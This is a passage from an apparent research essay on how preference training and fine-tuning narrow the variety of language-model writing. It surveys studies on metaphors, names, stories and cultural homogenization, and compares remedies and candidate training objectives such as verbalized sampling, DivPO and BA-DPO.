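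The correction doesn't make the models look much more varied. The rarer metaphors come largely from five models that tended to list several in one reply. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river. The effective number of comparisons, calculated with a related formula based on entropy, fell from 6.2 to 1.9. Time was also a favourable example for the original paper, because it produced the least variety within models of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

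Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the similarity scores is more serious. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of answers to the same query with that of answers to unrelated queries, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same query would score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the ideas were sorted. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers say the same thing.

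But some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Those unrelated pairs only give a sense of scale and aren't a matched baseline, a point also made in a milder version of their paper.

Neither team compared the models with people. Writers have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps making the comparison may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. The evidence is better for names and settings, because Hamilton and Mimno also checked amateur stories on Reddit and found the eleven words about as rare there as in published novels. The Reddit writers were responding to more specific prompts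 than "Write a story", but that can hardly explain a gap as large as the one for Elias.

### Equally good answers with unequal scores

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models give similar scores to answers that are equally good. They collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each of 750 answers and 25 comparing each of 500 pairs. Scores from reward models and AI judges tracked the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality, and when raters disagreed.

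Any judge would show part of this drop, because when answers have nearly equal human ratings, most of the remaining differences are noise that even a perfect reward model couldn't predict. A fairer test would measure how well half of the raters predict the other half on the same answers. The worry behind the test is still reasonable, because training with a small β magnifies even a slight gap between scores.

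### Which stage narrows the output

Researchers initially suspected that preference training caused the loss of variety, and a result from Robert Kirk and colleagues did much to establish this view. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* recounts their finding that RLHF made summaries less varied than instruction fine-tuning did, though it made no meaningful difference on general instructions. Several newer studies follow one model through every stage of training and reach different conclusions about how much each stage contributes to the loss.

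*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave the openings of 3,353 human stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*, to four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model and compared their continuations with the originals. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, another model with published training stages. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

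| Study and measure | Instruction fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues, reasoning line, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, direct-answer line, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Zhang and colleagues, poems | 46% | 24% | – |
| Li and colleagues, style across *New Yorker* continuations | 14% | 8% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues, five continuations of the same opening | 83% | 37–43% | 37–43% |

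Instruction fine-tuning accounts for the largest drop in variety in every row but the last, where most of the loss comes from DPO. The example answers used in fine-tuning seem to matter a great deal. Karouzos and colleagues' reasoning line was trained on the outputs of just two AI teachers and lost 62 percent of its variety at once. The direct-answer line started from that narrowed model, but further fine-tuning on answers from a wider range of sources restored a good part of the lost variety.

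Returning to the base model would overshoot human fiction, however. In Li and colleagues' test, its style varied six times as much across stories as that of the human originals, and 47 percent of its sentences expressed conflict, against about 20 percent of the human ones. Instruction fine-tuning reduced stylistic variety to 84 percent of the human level, and DPO reduced it to about half. If human fiction is the standard, much of the first drop removed an excess, and preference training caused most of the shortfall. By the end of training, only 7.5 percent of sentences expressed conflict, and 45 percent were neutral narration, against 29 percent in the originals. The model's continuations also moved between topics in more even steps than human writers do.

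The finished model also lost variety across texts, writing in nearly the same style whether the opening came from *The New Yorker* or from an amateur website, although the human endings differed sharply. The comparison is a little unfair, since one novelist would also vary less than all of a magazine's contributors. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether they noticed the similarity.

Training that makes stories less varied as a set may still benefit someone who reads only one of them. Karouzos and colleagues found that an AI judge preferred the finished Olmo model's stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, although the stories had lost 63 percent of their variety. A version that skipped both instruction fine-tuning and DPO kept nearly all its variety but won only about half its comparisons with the base model. On tasks with right answers, some of the lost variety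 was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 percent of the loss remained on one programming test and 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions.

### Was the narrowness there all along?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that base models already contain the narrow preferences and that later training brings them out. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the test topics. The model still settled on favourite comparisons, such as a river for time. They then added one metaphor per topic. Adding a metaphor that used the comparison the model already favoured raised that comparison to between 48 and 92 percent of answers, but the model did not adopt a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich.

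A prompt alone can produce the same loss of variety, without fine-tuning. When asked plainly to complete a metaphor, the base model compared time to many things, including rubber bands and worms. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87 percent of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, two other base models compared time to a thief in 85 and 76 percent of their metaphors.

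This fits the exact solution to the training objective, in which training multiplies the starting model's existing tendencies. But it doesn't show that narrowness comes from learning to predict human writing. Recent training data contain a lot of chatbot text, so a base model that imitates an assistant may be repeating what earlier assistants wrote. Fortier and colleagues suspect something like this of one of their three models. The sandwich also took hold once they included five to seven copies of it, so fine-tuning can introduce a new habit, though it takes more repetition. Their experiments covered only small models and five topics.

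This account doesn't explain the lighthouse stories as easily. Hamilton and Mimno searched the data behind one of their four models, Olmo 3, and found that the eleven words were rare in ordinary web text. Of the 78,958 stories used in post-training, 3,053 contained at least one of the words. These made up 8.0 percent of stories in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data, compared with 3.0 percent in the instruction data, which makes preference data a plausible cause.

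However, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen story in each preference pair. DPO learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses, so if the rejected stories contained just as many lighthouses, the pairs would not train the model to write more of them. Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation, which nobody has tested, that training steers models away from the many stories with copyrighted characters or sexual content and leaves the lighthouse keeper as the safe choice.

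### Asking for several answers at once

The cheapest remedies change the request and leave the model alone. Zhang and colleagues, whose account of typicality bias appeared earlier, call their method verbalized sampling. It works as follows:

1. Ask for five responses, each with its probability, instead of one response.
2. The model writes five candidates and gives a number for each.
3. If the reader wants only one, pick a candidate at random or according to the stated probabilities.
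4. For more unusual results, ask only for responses with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.1.

The idea is that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for a range of jokes gets a typical range. On a scale from 0 (identical meaning) to 100, average variety across models was:

| | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
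| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The last column is 1.6 to 2.1 times the first, but simply asking for five at once (the middle column) produces about 60 to 90 percent of the gain. For stories, however, human raters saw almost no extra variety in the plain lists (2.76 out of 4, against 2.74 for one at a time) and more in the lists with probabilities (3.06).

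The basic version lowered an AI judge's quality scores, which were in the sixties for poems, by 4.3 points for smaller models and 2.7 for larger ones. Two more elaborate versions avoided this. Having the model reason first left quality about the same, and asking for further batches in the same conversation raised it by 5 points for larger models. The 25.7 percent improvement in human evaluation that Zhang and colleagues report measures how varied people found the outputs; no human readers rated quality. Generating the extra candidates also takes more computing, most of it wasted if the reader sees only one.

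The benefit of asking for originality is less certain. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that, for instance, told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Embedding scores for variety rose a lot. The most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 34 percent of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the effective number of ideas didn't clearly increase. Unclassifiable answers roughly doubled, and some may have been original and others muddled. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality.

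Banning overused items can backfire. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) compared eight ways to stop 20 models from reusing character names, in 44,782 stories. Banning the usual names led the models to repeat new ones, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. A better method had the model write the story with blanks for the names and propose five sets of names with probabilities. A program then chose a set using a running tally of names from earlier stories. The chance that two characters in the collection shared a name fell from 7.3 to 0.4 percent, and most of the names still sounded natural. A tally like this could reduce repetition of names across all of an app's stories, which a request in a single chat can't do. The method works because names, unlike plots, are easy to count.

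### Changing what training rewards

Developers can also choose preference pairs that reward rare but good answers. Jack Lanchantin and colleagues proposed diverse preference optimization (DivPO) in 2025:

1. The model writes a pool of responses to one prompt.
2. A reward model separates the good responses from the poor ones.
3. The rarest good response becomes "chosen", and the most common poor response becomes "rejected".
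4. Ordinary DPO trains the model on these pairs.

DivPO changes only the training data, unlike the preference-matching correction discussed earlier, which changes the objective. Lanchantin and colleagues reported more varied stories with win rates similar to those from ordinary training, so quality didn't noticeably fall by that measure. John Joon Young Chung and colleagues use a related method, adding a term to DPO that gives responses credit for differing from others to the same prompt. Both methods rely on judging unusual text correctly, and reward models tend to make their largest errors on such text. If the cutoff for "good" is too low, the rarest response that passes may just be a strange one that the reward model overrated. Mozo Quesada and colleagues point out that such methods also require access to the model's weights and new training for every version.

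Calibration aims to match human variety rather than maximize variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* divides the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match, so a ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as the population does. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on individual people's answers to three large opinion surveys. At first, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level, and one that started close to it rose to a ratio of 2.22 before recovering. On programming tasks, fine-tuning also reduced the variety of two models that started with too much.

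The researchers prove that accurate imitation must eventually produce the right amount of variety. With $p$ for the human distribution of answers and $q$ for the model's,

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

This guarantee is useful for a survey question with five possible answers but of almost no use for stories. $C$ can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1, and divergence accumulates with length. A model that falls short of perfect prediction by 0.01 nats per token has a divergence of 10 over a thousand-token story. The experiments didn't include creative writing, so it remains unknown whether this method would make stories more varied and whether their quality would suffer. A developer would also have to choose whose variety to imitate, and Li and colleagues' magazine writers and amateurs would be very different targets.

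More fine-tuning doesn't always restore variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that adding ordinary instruction examples made stories less varied. They also found that larger instruction-tuned models had less variety than smaller ones, although larger base models had more. If a model takes on the variety of its examples, that would explain why training on survey answers from thousands of different people increases variety, while training on thousands of answers in one house style reduces it.

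Springer and colleagues' own remedy separates choosing a subject from writing about it. During pretraining, they put a short description before each document, giving its topic, main action and characters. The model thus learns to produce descriptions as varied as its training data. Instruction fine-tuning then teaches it to write a response that fits a given description, without training it on which descriptions to produce. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes a description and then a story to match. Models trained this way lost up to six times less variety than ordinary ones, and offered a better trade-off between variety and quality. The method takes a lot of work, because developers have to annotate the pretraining data and train the model again from the beginning. Springer and colleagues also focused on instruction fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the variety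 would survive later preference training.

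## From similar outputs to a more uniform culture

Suppose ten authors each write one story, and a reader reads all ten. The reader's satisfaction is the average quality of the stories plus 0.2 for each distinct plot. Without AI help, the stories average 6.5 and have nine distinct plots, for a total of 8.3. With AI help, each story improves by half a point, raising the average to 7.0, but there are only five distinct plots, so the total falls to 8.0. The reader is worse off even though every story is better. Premise 4, that what is better for each reader separately is better for audiences together, rules out this result.

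No author in the example has a reason to give up the AI, because her own story's rating would fall by half a point. If she gave it up and then found a new plot, the reader would gain 0.15 overall (0.2 for the plot, minus 0.05 for the lower average), but her own rating would still be lower. Blind comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem, because readers choose between one story and another, and they prefer the AI-assisted one.

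In this example, the AI-assisted stories would be worth more to the reader if they valued each plot at less than 0.125, and someone who reads only one of the ten loses nothing from the stories' similarity. Whether premise 4 fails in practice depends on how much AI improves each work, how much variety it removes, and what that variety is worth.

### Writers who share an assistant

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found this pattern in an often-cited experiment. In it, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one short idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1 percent higher than unaided ones for novelty and 9.0 percent higher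 for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they seemed. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a short creativity test, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of its group rose by 0.9 points with one AI idea and 0.7 with up to five. Each increase is about a tenth of the range among the unaided stories, and someone who read two or three of the stories might not notice it. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains but the public gets a narrower range of stories. However, their evaluators rated each story by itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loss of variety made reading the stories worse for anyone.

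The loss is much larger when AI does all the writing. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had stories written in six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories a different person did each step, and for others GPT-4 Turbo did them all. Raters gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. Diversity, or one minus the average similarity between stories from the same prompt, was 0.19 for AI and 0.53 for people. Two of the all-AI stories, produced separately, were about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

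Putting a person into an otherwise automated chain restored some of the variety, and the amount depended on the person's job. Final diversity was 0.21 when people only reviewed, 0.28 when they wrote the draft, 0.36 when they planned and 0.40 when they revised. None of these arrangements clearly changed creativity compared with the all-AI chains, although average creativity was lowest when people revised (4.54). When revising, people often dropped or transformed parts of the plot, whereas the AI mostly reworded and elaborated what was there.

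Every AI step used the same model at a fairly low randomness setting, so the all-AI chains resemble a public that leaves its writing entirely to one assistant. Similarity scores can also respond to length before content, according to the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), but in the chain experiment, a story's relative length had no relation to its diversity score.

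Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested whether adding a second assistant makes writers' ideas less alike. The 247 participants each wrote one argumentative and one creative essay, with five minutes for each. They worked alone, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, or with both models in different roles, such as one for imagination and one for structure. The average similarity of ideas across writers was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant is statistically significant but tiny, and the difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = .065). Both forms of help raised the essays' quality scores, but GPT-5.2, one of the assistants, did the scoring.

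In the experiments with small effects, people wrote the text themselves and the AI offered ideas or brief comments. The large effect came from stories written entirely by AI. The studies use different measures, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that variety depends heavily on how much of the writing people leave to AI.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which essays that people wrote with a preference-trained model varied less in meaning than essays they wrote with a base model. This is the most direct evidence that post-training, and not just AI help in general, makes people's writing more alike. The preference-trained model, InstructGPT, had gone through both instruction fine-tuning and RLHF, so the result doesn't show which was responsible.

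The evidence from student essays is more mixed. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 essays under three different instructions and GPT-5 score the results. The variance of scores for cohesion (how well the parts connect) fell by 68 to 78 percent. When the instruction was simply to improve the essay, the least cohesive third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5 and the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12. The essays became more uniform in cohesion mostly because the badly organized ones improved.

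Scores for the depth of argument became about half as variable when GPT-5-mini improved or freely rewrote the essays, but 89 percent more variable when it was told to strengthen the argument with counterarguments. However, the spread of scores measures differences in quality rather than content, since a thousand essays could make the same counterargument with varying skill. Students also took no part in the rewriting, so nobody could reject a suggestion.

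### Whose style the suggestions favour

If writers converge, some have to change more than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write to a boss asking for leave. About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and it tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 when neither group had AI and 0.54 when both did.

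Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's AI-assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones to see which group's writing had shifted. AI brought the Indian participants' essays closer to the unaided American essays by 0.22 standard deviations, and the American participants' essays closer to the unaided Indian essays by 0.12. Both groups' writing probably shifted towards the model's, which was already closer to the Americans'. Suggested text made up 53 percent of the Indian participants' essays and 42 percent of the Americans', which may partly explain why the Indian essays shifted more.

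The pull isn't always towards the West. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 175 Japanese and American employees write three emails to a supervisor, each in their own language. They wrote one alone, one from a direct AI draft and one from an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words:

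| Average change from unaided emails | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | 3.70 | 0.23 |
| American writers | 0.53 | 4.90 |

Writers departed most from their usual style when the draft clashed with it. This follows almost automatically, since 87 to 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. But it shows how readily people send an email in a style that isn't theirs, even when they have to confirm on screen that they want to send it to their boss.

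Sakai and colleagues chose drafts that differed as much as possible, so ordinary use would probably change people's style less. All three models they tried also wrote much less directly when prompted in Japanese. A Japanese employee writing in Japanese may therefore get a draft close to local custom, but an Indian employee writing in English gives the model no similar clue from the choice of language.

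### Books, papers and code

AI text already makes up a large part of some markets. According to Dibia, monthly book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that a detector flagged nearly 20 percent of about 14,000 self-published novels as largely AI-generated, up 41 percent in a year. These estimates rely on detectors, whose accuracy varies with how people produced the text.

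A flood of similar books can make a market less varied without removing a single human book. Suppose, in another invented example, that human novels are spread evenly over 100 plots, AI novels are spread evenly over three others, and a fifth of all novels are by AI. The chance that two random novels share a plot is

$$C = \frac{0.8^2}{100} + \frac{0.2^2}{3} \approx 0.0197$$

The effective number of plots, $1/C$, falls from 100 to about 51, although 103 plots are now on sale. Readers who pick novels at random will meet more repetition, but those who search carefully have lost nothing unless human novels become harder to find or authors stop writing them.

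There is some evidence that human novels are becoming harder to find. Dibia writes that the AI-heavy novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample displaced novels without detected AI text from top sales ranks. But *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites work by Reimers and Waldfogel finding that books with detected AI text had lower ratings and sales than human ones. Both findings can be true if most AI books fail and a few succeed. Neither shows whether human authors are giving up.

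*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found no simple trend toward uniformity in 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence lengths stayed equally varied. Shared four-word phrases were about a tenth more common in 2021–2025 than in the previous decade, but that period began well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The paper suggests that researchers adopt AI unevenly and edit what it produces, so published prose needn't be as uniform as raw AI output.

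Computer code shows a similar split between form and ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that programming submissions became more alike in syntax after ChatGPT's release, but not comparably so in meaning. Programmers also quickly converged on 42 as their "random seed", an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, but this convergence is harmless. The same paper cites research by Sourati and colleagues that found declining linguistic diversity across social media, news and scientific text, so the evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed.

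### The feedback loop

The larger worry is that each round of narrowing could feed the next. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, suggest that models with narrow output make their users' writing more alike, and that later models then learn from the resulting text. Readers' tastes could add to this if people come to prefer the style they see most often and reward it when they rate outputs. The evidence for each link varies:

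| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI text enters the culture | Strong for self-published books, apart from detector errors |
| People who write with AI write more alike | Good, but mostly from single sessions |
| They keep writing that way without AI | Conjecture |
| Readers who see more AI text rate its style higher | Conjecture |
| Raters' taste for the familiar enters training | Some, but without a link to reading AI text |
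| Models that learn from AI text lose variety | Experiments show it, but the size of the effect in real training data is uncertain |

*Technohybridism* (2026) also notes that most studies of AI-assisted writing cover single sessions or limited samples, which can't reveal a change that builds over years. Sakai and colleagues expect people who receive AI-styled emails may gradually adopt the style, but they didn't study the recipients.

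More exposure could even lower ratings, as it did for Kinkade's paintings. If readers tire of a style and rate it lower, models trained on those ratings would use it less.

Whether training on AI text makes later models worse depends on what else is in the training data. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that models deteriorated over successive generations when AI text replaced human text, but not when developers kept the human text and added AI text to it.

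A calculation shows how much human writers' habits matter. Suppose 55 percent of new stories are in a plain style, raters prefer that style 52 to 48, and each new model starts from the current mix of stories. Training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the plain style by $(0.52/0.48)^{10}$, or about 2.2, so the first model writes 73 percent of its stories in that style. Suppose AI writes a fifth of all new stories. If human writers stay at 55 percent, the plain style levels off at about 59 percent of all stories. If they copy the overall mix of the previous generation, the plain style's share reaches 83 percent after ten generations and keeps rising.

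These numbers are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on them. A steady supply of people who write as they please limits the narrowing, even if every model amplifies the majority's taste. Whether people will keep writing that way without AI is one of the links with the least evidence.

### Why the culture might stay varied

General readers barely agreed with each other about which excerpts were better, which leaves room for many kinds of book. Models could serve tastes that publishers ignore, because a novel for two hundred people may not be worth a year of an author's time but could easily be worth an afternoon with a model. But someone has to ask for the unusual book. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* observes that readers of genre fiction return for the same tropes, so a seller who follows demand may produce more books with those tropes instead.

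Human work could also gain value as AI work becomes common, much as handmade furniture did after factories appeared. The disclosure penalty gives this some support. But buyers can pay extra for human writing only if they can identify it, and AI-assisted novels often carry no label. In 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an outside analysis found that it was largely AI-generated, but few self-published novels get that kind of scrutiny.

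Standardization is also much older than AI. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (Hua and Raley, 2026) describes how academies, schools and grammar books set the standard for proper language for centuries, often at the expense of dialects. Popular music also became more uniform without language models. In "Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music" (2012), Joan Serrà and colleagues analysed nearly half a million recordings from 1955 to 2010 and found that the transitions between pitches became less varied and the sounds more alike.

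These precedents show that a culture can survive a good deal of standardization, though it may still lose something. Hua and Raley add that writers could argue with the old judges and sometimes won, so that rejected vernaculars later became literature. They think writers can't appeal to a reward model in this way. That's true of the model itself, but its developers can listen to objections and retrain it, and many schoolchildren couldn't expect as much from an examiner. The bigger difference is scale, since a single company's default style now reaches people across the world at once.

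Some uniformity is useful. Dhingra points out that people want the same answer every time to a factual question and consistent refusals of dangerous requests, but want variety in creative work and in how models portray different groups of people. Peter and colleagues also say that diversity shouldn't be a goal in itself, because maximizing it could bring back toxic text. An argument for variety in stories therefore needs a reason that wouldn't equally justify variety in spelling.

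### What variety is good for

Variety makes today's readers more likely to find stories that suit them, and it keeps the tenth story from feeling like the first. These benefits are limited. A reader gains little from the thousandth plot, and may prefer five good stories to nine mediocre ones. If these were the only benefits, premise 4 would often be close to true, because the improvement in each story could outweigh the loss of variety.

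A stronger reason to preserve variety is that nobody knows what future readers will value. If each distinct plot among the ten stories has an independent 10 percent chance of becoming something later generations treasure, the chance that at least one does is 61 percent with nine plots and 41 percent with five. Present ratings can't measure this benefit because future readers don't contribute to them.

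Hua and Raley argue that an optimization procedure can measure how improbable a text is but can't distinguish a mistake from an invention. People often can't either, at least at first. Unusual work survived in the past less because its first audience judged it wisely than because somebody wrote and published it anyway.

John Stuart Mill made a related argument for "experiments in living" in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that people differ in what makes them flourish, and that society discovers better ways to live partly by letting some people try unpopular ones. The same argument applied to public debate is a reason to care about which ideas a model leaves out. When Peter and colleagues asked eight families of models for solutions to climate change, post-training made renewable energy far more common in the answers, while political change and alternative economic systems became rarer. For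 poverty and homelessness, universal basic income became more common and reform of landlords' practices rarer. The omitted ideas may be bad, but people need to encounter them to judge them.

Variety matters most to people whose tastes differ from the average, which can be nearly everyone. In a last invented example, readers divide equally among ten regional styles. Each reader likes their own region's style best, a neutral style second, and the other nine styles least. In a blind comparison with any regional style, 90 percent of readers choose the neutral style, although it is nobody's favourite. If the starting model uses all eleven styles equally, training raises the neutral style's share from 9 percent to 47 percent at β = 1, and to 89 percent at β = 0.5. Readers then usually get their second choice, and writers who learn from the model what good prose sounds like have less reason to use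 the style they grew up with.

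## Candidate objectives for preference training

Training on average blind preference gave readers in ten regions a neutral style that none of them liked best. Developers could train models towards a different target, and their choice affects single replies as well as whole cultures.

Suppose Tomasz asks a model for a poem to read at his grandmother's funeral. He mentions that she kept bees, drove a bus and never threw away a piece of string. The model writes three drafts. The rhymed draft is about stars and rest, and would suit almost anyone's grandmother. The lake draft describes an afternoon the model invented, when she taught him to swim. The plain draft doesn't rhyme and mentions only the bees, the bus and the string.

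The table gives invented scores for the drafts under six targets. The scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, so only the differences within a row matter.

| Target | Rhymed | Lake | Plain | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average blind preference | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | Lake |
| Preference with the source disclosed | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Rhymed |
| Trained readers' judgment | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Plain |
| Tomasz's reflective preference | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | Plain |
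| Tomasz's personal reward | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Rhymed |
| Norms for an assistant | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.4 | Plain |

Blind raters assume that a grandson wrote the lake draft and find it moving. When they learn that AI wrote all three drafts, they take 0.3 off each and another 0.6 off the lake draft, whose memory is invented. Trained readers find the star imagery unoriginal. Looking back after a year, Tomasz would be glad to have read something that was about his grandmother, and embarrassed if an aunt had asked him about the lake. His personal reward is based on his past choices, so it favors rhyme, which he has always picked for birthday verses. The last row scores the drafts by the standards of a careful assistant, who wouldn't give him a false memory to read out as his own.

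Real targets would agree more often than these do, but training exaggerates their disagreements. If the starting model writes the three kinds of draft equally often and β is 0.1, it produces the lake draft 98 percent of the time after training on blind preference, compared with 11 percent after training on disclosed preference.

All six targets can use the same training objective, a reward minus a KL penalty. They differ in whose judgment the reward estimates and how people form that judgment:

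| Target | The model should write what... | Data | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average blind preference | most raters choose without knowing the source | Quick comparisons by many people | Preferentists, and much current practice |
| Disclosed preference | people choose when they know AI wrote it | The same comparisons with true labels | People who agree with Dutton that a work's origin matters |
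| Trained readers' judgment | experienced readers think is better | Comparisons by people with training | Hume, and Mill in the case of pleasures |
| Reflective preference | a person would endorse after information, experience and thought | Later ratings, or a discussion before rating | Railton; Kanwal and Tran |
| Separate rewards | this person or group prefers | Many choices, with a record of who made each | Researchers who want models to serve plural values |
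| Role norms | meets agreed standards for an assistant | Written standards, and judgments of whether outputs meet them | Tan and colleagues |

### The average blind vote

Average blind preference has advantages. It counts every rater equally, raters can't be swayed by famous names, and the data are cheap. Developers also don't need a theory of what is good for people, so their own taste has less influence.

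Fitting one reward to many people's choices records hasty first readings and also favours whatever few people rank low. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that it is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. If voters rank eleven styles, a first place is worth 10 points and a last place 0. A neutral style that comes second on every ballot averages 9. A regional style that gets 10 points from a tenth of the voters and about 4 from everyone else averages 4.6. The rule can suit an occasion like a funeral, where a poem that every relative quite likes may be better than one that a few love, but it suits someone reading a book alone much less well.

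### What disclosure changes

People who use a chatbot know that they are reading AI output. Raters who know the source therefore judge under more realistic conditions than blind raters do, which is the best argument for disclosure. But disclosure does little to rank one output against another, because an equal penalty $d$ on two AI-written candidates cancels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((r_A - d) - (r_B - d)\big) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

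Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) point out in *BA-DPO* that DPO can't detect any change in reward that both responses in a pair share.

Collecting scores instead of comparisons wouldn't help, because a penalty that lowers every response's score by the same amount also has no effect on the exact solution to the training objective. A proportional penalty would have a small effect. The average penalty in the experiments by Raj and his colleagues was 6.2 percent. If every story lost that share of its rating, the gaps between stories would also shrink by 6.2 percent, but their order would stay the same.

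Disclosure can change the order only if the penalty depends on what the text contains. Suppose raters subtract an extra amount $e$ from drafts that feign a personal memory, and let $m$ be 1 for such drafts and 0 for others. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B - e\,(m_A - m_B)\big)$$

With $e = 0.6$, informing raters moves the rhymed draft from 0.4 behind the lake draft to 0.2 ahead. Blind raters choose the lake draft 60 percent of the time, and informed raters choose the rhymed one 55 percent of the time. Informed raters would probably also score condolences that begin "when I lost my own mother" lower. We can't infer the size of $e$ from Nakano and colleagues' finding that disclosure hurts letters more than encyclopedia entries, because they compared different kinds of text, and two drafts of the same letter might lose equally.

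The constant part of the penalty matters when one of the options isn't AI writing. The model could ask Tomasz a few questions and help him tidy up his own lines. Suppose blind raters would give the resulting poem 0.8, below the lake draft's 1.4. If the poem escapes the penalty because he wrote it himself, it still scores 0.8 after disclosure and beats all three AI drafts, the best of which scores 0.7. A developer who thinks the source matters should therefore spend less effort on labelling pairs of AI drafts and more on comparing writing for people with helping them write.

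The main failure of disclosed preference is that it mixes relevant objections with prejudice. It also leaves unclear whose knowledge should count. Tomasz knows where the poem came from, but the mourners, who are the audience, don't.

### Which leanings count as bias

The penalty for feigned memories has the same mathematical form as a prejudice against a dialect. A developer might want to keep one and remove the other. Ferrara and colleagues' method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), makes this possible. The developer declares a feature, such as length, and the method estimates how strongly each rater leans towards it:

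$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \theta_k(\delta_A - \delta_B)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_k$ is rater $k$'s leaning. A vote has less influence on the language model when the rater's leaning already explains it, and more when it goes against that leaning.

To test the method, Ferrara and colleagues signed a set of AI responses with names associated with women or men and with black or white people. They then simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured women's names and names associated with black people. Before training, a small model signed with a woman's name about half the time. It did so 96 percent of the time after ordinary DPO and 54 to 55 percent of the time after BA-DPO. Across gender and race, and across two models, BA-DPO removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift that DPO had caused.

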